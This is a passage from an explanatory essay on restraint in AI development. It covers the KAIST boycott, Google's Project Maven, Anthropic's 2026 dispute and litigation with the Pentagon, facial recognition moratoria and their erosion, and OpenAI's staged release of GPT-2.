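Researchers have had more success pressuring a single institution. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a center for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, organized by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or collaborate with it. They would end the boycott when KAIST's president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

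The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance almost immediately, and Walsh's group called off the boycott within a week. The threat worked because a research university depends on foreign collaborators and because its president could meet the boycotters' condition with one statement. The researchers got a public promise, but it may not have changed what anyone did. Shin said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, the center stayed open, Hanwha remained an arms company, and the researchers had no way to inspect the work.

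Google employees objected to their own company's work on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. Analysts and commanders still decided what to attack, but many employees thought the project was a step toward autonomous weapons. In April 2018 thousands of them signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published principles for its use of AI that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

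The protesters got what they asked for. AI engineers were scarce, so Google could not easily replace people who left, and the contract was worth little to a company of its size. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir, a data analysis company, came to run the project's main software.

A company's principle binds it only as long as its leaders want to keep it. Google removed its principle against weapons in February 2025, after a little under seven years. Two executives, including the head of Google DeepMind, argued at the time that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Military contracts had by then become worth far more. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed one worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle,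 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The most serious recent test began with one of those contracts. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used its model Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. But its terms prohibited two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

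Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what happened next, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 an official ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

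Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Only the second is an objection in principle. The first would lapse if the technology became reliable, although the company named no test for deciding when it had. The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses its tools. It also said it had no interest in either prohibited use, so the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set limits.

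Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse the same demands. OpenAI still stepped in as a replacement within hours of Hegseth's deadline, announcing an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than thirty employees of the two companies later supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing.

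It is hard to tell from outside how firm those limits are. Contract papers that the government released to The Intercept, a news site, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) includes OpenAI's response that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this hours later. The papers therefore do not establish whether OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's request.

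### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label applied only to the use of Claude in work done directly under the department's contracts, so most customers were unaffected. But the company later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

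In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. If the military was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and one of the two designations.

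The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It accepted Hegseth's argument that military operations might fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

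This concern is legitimate, since a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin had agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for measures that affect more than the military's own purchases and systems.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that favored the executive.

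The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven, which had been using Claude, had switched months earlier. Michael said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's technology chief said in October that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. But the military had relied on a single model for its classified work, which is about as much leverage as a supplier can have, and it still found substitutes in roughly seven months.

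Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the two prohibited uses. It also made the limits a public issue, and OpenAI felt it had to say that it had similar ones. But Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on one company's model, so the next supplier that refuses will have less leverage.

### Does abstaining strengthen worse actors?

The usual argument against refusing is that it leaves powerful weapons to less scrupulous people, since careless companies will supply the army if careful ones drop out, and democracies' enemies won't hold back even if democracies do. Google's executives made a version of this argument in 2025. Amodei accepts much of it, which is why Anthropic sold Claude to the military in the first place.

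Critics of a refusal often combine this argument with the claim that somebody else will do the work anyway, but the second claim weakens the first. A refusal does almost no harm to the country's defense if another company can immediately do the work just as well. If no other company can, the refusal does limit what the military can do, and people can debate whether that is good. Michael's account of the switch from Claude implies that Anthropic's refusal did little harm to American defense, but also that it restrained the military very little.

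The argument against refusing is strongest when the substitute is nearly as capable but less careful. The contract papers Biddle obtained show that the Pentagon expected AI companies to help shape how it used their technology, and a company that leaves gives up that influence. But a supplier that will never leave has little bargaining power, and Anthropic lost its place because it tried to use its influence to set limits.

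The case against unilateral restraint depends on what alternatives a country has. The 1949 committee could recommend giving up the Super because the United States already had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack. An army whose drones stop working whenever the enemy jams their radio links may have no such alternative.

Governments also often overestimate or underestimate their enemies. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Allied project, although Germany never came close to building one. After the war, American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. Governments therefore have poor grounds for rejecting every proposal for restraint because of a worst-case estimate, or for disarming because of an optimistic one.

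An agreement that binds both sides would avoid the problem, but only if each could tell whether the other was keeping it. Fermi and Rabi argued that this was possible for the hydrogen bomb, because a test could be detected from far away. Autonomous weapons offer no equivalent signal. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an observer who sees it strike may be unable to tell which it did.

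## Did the moratoria on facial recognition stop its spread?

The moratoria did not stop facial recognition from spreading. Researchers began asking for limits around 2018, when the software was already on sale and on millions of phones. They and civil rights groups persuaded more than a dozen American cities to ban police from using it, and three of the largest technology companies to promise not to sell it to police. But many companies make facial recognition, so police can buy it from another supplier if one refuses, just as other AI companies took Anthropic's place when it turned down the Pentagon's terms. By 2026, immigration agents were using the technology on American streets.

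### Checking one face or searching for a match

Facial recognition software is used for verification and identification. Verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveler against a passport photo. Identification compares one image with a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots, to find out who the person is. In both cases, the software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score is above a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

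Searching is harder because every face in the gallery is another chance to make a mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best performer in US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests in March 2026 missed one in 500 true matches between two mugshots, at a cutoff that falsely matched one in a million pairs of different people. If errors were independent, using that cutoff to search 1.6 million mugshots of other people would carry about an 80% chance of at least one false match.

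Searches therefore need a stricter cutoff. The best system in early 2025 wrongly matched someone in about one of every 300 searches of a gallery that size. But mugshots are clear, front-facing photographs. When NIST compared kiosk images with visa photos, the system that did best on mugshots missed about one true match in 30. Stills from surveillance cameras are often much worse than kiosk images.

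The two jobs also raise different objections. People who unlock a phone with their face have usually chosen to do so, but the police can search for someone's face without that person knowing. Most of the calls for a halt were about this second use.

### What Gender Shades measured

The best-known evidence of bias came from a related task, telling whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well commercial software did this. Existing test sets consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (86% in one case), so a product could score well while failing on people with darker skin.

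Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the photographs.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
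|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, which hid how badly they did on darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality between countries could not fully explain the gap, because a similar pattern appeared among the South African members alone, whose photos were the most consistent.

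The researchers sent their results to the companies before publishing them, and all three soon released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which had not been in the first test, had an error rate of 31%. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon's earlier performance, but it suggests that naming companies publicly pushed them to improve. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender feature.

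### Why better accuracy did not settle the argument

Facial recognition also became more accurate, with the lowest error rate in NIST's mugshot searches falling by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. This weakens the case for a halt based only on the software making too many mistakes.

The concern about racial bias still applies. Among the ten best verification systems in NIST's tests, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists' researchers that in practice the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. NIST (2019) had also found large differences between products, and the most equitable were among the most accurate at searching, so a careful buyer could avoid some of the problem.

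People also contributed to many of the worst errors. By March 2026, false matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. Police with no corroborating evidence arrested Christopher Gatlin after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face, and he spent 17 months in jail. A better algorithm might not have found the right man in that picture, but a rule against arresting people on a match alone would have protected Gatlin. Detroit's police accepted such a rule in 2024, when the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man arrested after a false match.

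The objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as facial recognition improves, because a government that can reliably name everybody at a protest threatens protesters more than one that keeps getting the names wrong. Joy Buolamwini argued that facial analysis "regardless of accuracy is not immune to abuse".

### A pledge without the main sellers

She wrote that in support of the Safe Face Pledge, which her organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, launched with a Georgetown University privacy center in December 2018. Companies that signed promised not to allow lethal uses of their facial analysis technology, not to allow police to use it without legal safeguards, and to be open about any sale to a government. They also promised to address bias and write these commitments into their business practices.

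Three companies, Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, signed the pledge at its launch, according to Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics*. Yoti sold digital identity checks, and Simprints worked on development projects in Africa and South Asia. Neither business depended on the police searches that most worried the campaigners. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM did not sign at the launch. Prominent AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, endorsed the pledge, but they had no facial recognition products to withhold.

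The organizers closed the Safe Face Pledge in February 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League's page about the pledge gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that the pledge could not bind companies that did not want to sign, and by then campaigners had been more successful with city councils.

### Joseph Redmon leaves the field

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, who created the program YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), wrote on Twitter that he had given up computer vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". YOLO finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass, fast enough for live video. It doesn't identify people, but surveillance systems and drones can use detectors of this kind to locate them.

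In April 2020, Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had been maintaining a version of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two colleagues in Taiwan. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June. Other developers have continued the series, which reached its twelfth version in 2025.

Redmon had already released his code for anyone to use, so others could improve it without him. He kept his promise, and he had not formally asked anyone else to stop, but his withdrawal apparently did not slow the technology. If he had left before publishing YOLO, he might have delayed it a little, although other groups were also working on fast detectors.

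### San Francisco and the cities that followed

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban did not apply to businesses, residents or federal agencies. It also changed little for the police, because they had stopped testing the technology in 2017.

The first draft was meant to prevent searches for strangers, but it also technically covered city-owned iPhones, whose users could verify themselves by face to unlock them. In December 2019 the supervisors amended it to allow such devices.

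Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, banned city use of facial recognition in the summer of 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Boston's police were not using the technology, and their commissioner had called it unreliable. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 and also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

By early 2022, well over 80 million Americans, nearly a quarter of the population, lived where the law banned or heavily restricted facial recognition, according to *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy, Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology*, a press release reposted by drwebdomain (2022). That total combines bans with weaker restrictions, so it overstates how many people a moratorium protected.

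### Three companies and a professional society in 2020

The largest companies each made a different promise in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis.

IBM was the first company to withdraw from facial recognition, and it went the furthest. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that the company had told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. IBM set no date or condition for returning to the business.

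Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition product, for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. It continued to supply organizations that looked for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon had been under pressure since 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence cutoff of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a police force might well leave the default in place.

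Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to police until there was a national law. Michigan Public (2020) reported that he also said Microsoft had not been selling the technology to police, so the company was promising to continue what it was already doing.

The main call from computer scientists came after all three announcements. On June 30 the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, asked for an immediate suspension of all private and government uses that could foreseeably harm people's established rights. Its chair, James Hendler, said the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet "reliably unbiased enough" for decisions about people's lives and liberty (ACM, 2020). The committee listed principles on accuracy, transparency and accountability that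 future rules could build on. It had no power over sellers or buyers, and it did not say who would decide when a use was safe enough to resume.

### How the companies' promises lasted

Congress passed no such law, so Amazon's and Microsoft's temporary measures became open-ended. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The condition Microsoft set for ending its measure has also never been met.

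Amazon says it has kept its word, but outsiders have had trouble verifying this. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, which can analyze objects and text as well as match faces. Neither the department nor Amazon would tell FedScoop, a news site on government technology, whether the FBI could use the face matching. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police, but Amazon denies it (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

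Amazon's promise to keep Rekognition from police did not cover armies. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military unit uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with the software in early 2024, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon's cloud division responded that it could not see what customers did with its services, which also makes it harder to believe that the company could detect every forbidden use by police.

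IBM's exit was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that would include facial matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 decision because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

A more basic weakness was that the promises came from well-known companies with only a small share of the market. Pisani, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that most police departments bought face-scanning software from lesser-known firms. These specialists kept selling it after the well-known companies stopped.

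### Clearview AI never joined

Clearview AI, a company founded in New York, became the best known of those specialists. It copied photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, and lets investigators search the collection for a face. It had about three billion images when the public first learned of it in January 2020, and it now claims more than 70 billion. The Federation of American Scientists lists it among the products that American police and federal agencies use most.

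Appeals to conscience had little effect on Clearview because selling to police was its main business, the photographs were already online, and it did not depend on the researchers who objected. Lawsuits had more effect. The ACLU and other groups sued in 2020 under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. The settlement barred Clearview from selling access to most businesses and to state and local police in Illinois, but still allowed federal agencies to use it, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. European regulators have fined the company tens of millions of euros, though Clearview has disputed that European law applies to it.

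### Repeals and ways around the bans

Several governments loosened their bans or let them lapse as worry about crime grew. Virginia in effect banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it for listed purposes a year later. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and in July 2022 let its police request searches when investigating violent crimes. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and legislators did not renew it.

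Where bans survived, some officers asked other police departments to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had made at least five such requests since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department.

New Orleans had a larger breach. In 2025 the Post revealed that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, had spent two years scanning the streets with more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones when the software matched a face to a wanted person. The 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects, with checks on each request, but did not provide for continuous scanning. The police chief suspended the automatic alerts that April, shortly before the story ran. The city's ban and its later rules both targeted the police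 department's own use, but a private network could do the scanning for it.

### Did the bans make a difference where they applied?

Judging by the available numbers, the moratoria seem to have reduced police use of facial recognition, but by less than a simple comparison with New York implies. New York has no ban, and its police made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in their first five years of using it. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have made about 270. They are known to have made only a handful of requests in a similar period, which is far fewer, even allowing for some that nobody recorded.

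San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition before the ban, and only about a tenth of American police departments use it. Cities that ban it also tend to have voters and officials who dislike it, so much of the difference in use between cities with and without bans might have existed anyway. The clearest effect of a ban was probably to stop a reluctant police force from adopting the software later, when it was better and crime was a higher political priority.

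Politico found that in roughly the first ten months after New Orleans loosened its ban on facial recognition, police completed only 15 searches. Nine produced no match, and three of the other six were wrong. The ban had evidently prevented very little, while Project NOLA's cameras, which operated outside the official process, contributed to dozens of arrests.

Studies of facial recognition and crime compare cities that adopted the technology with cities that did not, so they don't directly test the effect of bans. Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and his colleagues found in 2022 that police use of facial recognition was associated with larger racial disparities in arrests. In 2024 they found that cities that adopted it had larger falls in homicide and other serious violence, with no increase in racial disparity in arrests for violent crimes. Other differences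 between the cities could partly explain both results. But if facial recognition did contribute to the falls in violence, a city that bans it gives up that benefit.

### Europe's prohibition and its exceptions

The European Union wrote its limits into the AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The Act bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its collection. It also bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with three exceptions:

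- looking for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Officers then need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live identification, but national governments insisted on the exceptions.

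The Act's larger gap is that police may search recorded footage after an event under lighter rules than those for live identification. A demonstrator may care little whether police identify them that afternoon or the following week. The Act also exempts national security. In March 2025, Hungary authorized facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches, which was a minor offense. Lawyers and campaigners argued that this broke the Act, partly because a search soon after the footage is taken could count as live.

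Britain, which is outside the EU, has no such prohibition. London's Metropolitan Police reported 100 arrests from a trial of facial recognition on mounted street cameras.

### Immigration agents, shops and phones in 2026

The biggest recent expansion in the United States has come from the federal government, which cities cannot regulate. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security launched Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan strangers' faces and check their identity and immigration status. The department's agencies had previously used facial recognition mainly at ports of entry and in investigations of child sexual exploitation. By January 2026 agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

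An internal Department of Homeland Security document states that people cannot decline a scan by ICE and CBP's face-recognition app, and that the government will keep the images for 15 years, even those of citizens. The department says it has formal privacy oversight and strict limits on the data. But Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* found that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, and that the department had dropped its own privacy rules before approving it.

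Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to give local police in possibly more than a thousand agencies access to a face-scanning app, according to Cox (2026), *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some local officers already had an ICE facial recognition app by June. A city's ban may still forbid its own officers to use the app, but federal agents can scan people in that city.

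Only Congress could stop the spread of facial recognition. On September 25, 2026, five Democrats reintroduced a bill, first proposed in 2020, that would ban federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some federal grants depend on states passing matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). No earlier version passed.

Meanwhile, consumers have willingly adopted the technology. An estimated 131 million Americans use it every day, for example to unlock phones or banking apps. In 2021, Facebook stopped recognizing people in users' photographs and deleted more than a billion face records, but its parent company, Meta, began using facial recognition again in 2024 to detect scam advertisements and help people recover accounts.

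The newest bans cover shops, which are harder to avoid than an optional phone feature. In 2023 federal regulators imposed a five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid after its stores wrongly treated customers as shoplifters. The supermarket chain Wegmans still uses the technology to spot people accused of shoplifting. On May 26, 2026, after Wegmans disclosed that it was scanning faces, Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using facial recognition (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*).

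## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

When Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police, other companies kept selling it. OpenAI took a similar risk in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually coherent text, knowing that other groups could build their own. It chose staged release, publishing the model in steps while watching for misuse. Within nine months, anyone could download the full version.

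### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can continue a news story or an essay for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. The company therefore withheld the largest model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it.

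OpenAI restricted what it published but did not stop its research, and it thought nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. It hoped the restriction would limit how many groups published a copy at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. It called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons given |
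|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, many useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Hardly more convincing than the previous size, still no strong evidence of misuse |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with selected partners, who studied how people might misuse them.

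### Was the text convincing, and could anyone detect it?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how readers reacted to news articles completed by GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, let it write the rest and picked the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found the fake articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

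A spammer working at scale would not choose each article by hand, so the researchers repeated the test with an automated process. On a ten-point scale of credibility, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) add in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full account of the episode, that many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. The larger increase between the first two models suggests that OpenAI had taken the bigger risk in August, when it released the 774-million-parameter model.

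GPT-2's writing was harder to detect than it first seemed. A simple program that counted words and word pairs could tell it from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time.

That is too low for practical use. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts that people wrote, so about five of every six flags will be wrong. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A determined user could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its detectors fell from about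 84% to 76%.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI's staff watched websites and forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. Most of the talk followed press coverage of OpenAI's announcement and had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had evidently created some of the interest. Lewis and colleagues describe the same danger in public disputes over hazardous biology.

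Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed what a more capable group might do. They trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, and the copies produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology.

This evidence supported the releases only weakly. Monitoring public forums can reveal careless amateurs, but intelligence agencies and professional criminals do not discuss their plans there, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. While the largest model stayed private, a lack of misuse could mean either that the model was harmless or that withholding it was working.

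### Two students, two decisions

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator was Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, who trained his version with computing time that Google gave researchers for free. He announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI. He did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he expected that somebody would one day build a model that was, and he wanted the field to have accepted safety norms by then. Leahy later wrote that his copy never performed as well as the original, so publishing it might have changed little.

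Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently completed master's degrees at Brown University, made the opposite choice. On August 22, 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, they published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They too got the computing, worth about $50,000, free from Google. They argued that many others could build such a model, and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text.

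OpenAI had therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, not nine. This was a mild case of the unilateralist's curse, since one group published while most of the others that could have done so held back. OpenAI could not estimate the odds of another group publishing well, because laboratories kept unfinished work private and it learned little about how far other replications had progressed.

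By November other organizations had also released larger language models. OpenAI stuck to its schedule anyway, waiting the last few weeks to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process", not to keep the capability from anyone.

### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal?

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) summed up the largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. Six months later, researchers still disagreed about whether withholding the model had been a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

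Others worried that withholding the model would hinder open research. Scientists normally check each other's results by running the same model, and few universities could afford to train one this large. OpenAI's partners had access, but each had to negotiate a legal agreement first.

The critics were probably right that GPT-2 posed little danger. It often repeated itself or drifted off topic, and users typically needed several attempts to get a good passage. No major disinformation campaign is known to have depended on it, even after the full release. The critics had a weaker case that the staged release was a publicity stunt. OpenAI certainly got publicity, but it also spent months on partnerships and detection research that a stunt would not have needed.

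The better defense of the staged release is that it was practice for handling dangerous models, which holds even if GPT-2 was not one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how others might misuse what they released. With a weak model, unnecessary caution would lose the field some months of research on that model, whereas a first attempt with a dangerous model might fail and do much more harm. But an alarm about a harmless model also gives people who remember it a reason to discount the next alarm.

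For a time, other laboratories copied the practice. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington staged the release of GROVER, a model that wrote fake news, and the software company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, and published a template for sharing models under contract. All of this was voluntary, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked a principled way to weigh the risks and benefits of a release in advance.

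### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered such a method in their 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing a result helps attackers to the extent that they can use it and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders to the extent that they have the resources to look for a countermeasure, an effective one exists, and it can easily reach everyone who needs it.

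Computer security researchers had long favored disclosing software flaws, because the maker can usually send users a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same is true of AI research. Fake news exploits readers' trust, which can't be patched. If the countermeasure is weak or slow, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

By this test, the decision about GPT-2 had small effects either way. Attackers with any skill could have built or downloaded something similar, and the defenders' best countermeasure was a detector that was wrong one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, a delay protects people only if they can use the time to make themselves safer.

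### From a paid interface to leaked weights

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through a paid interface instead of releasing it in stages. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got a reply, but never received a copy of the model. OpenAI could therefore watch for misuse and cut people off, which it could not do to anyone who had downloaded GPT-2. It could also charge for every use. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing both safety and competition. Secrecy was profitable by then, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether OpenAI was acting out of caution or commercial interest.

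Other groups set out to build open versions. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, helped found one of them, EleutherAI, in July 2020. It released a series of models in the style of GPT-3, reaching 20 billion parameters in February 2022.

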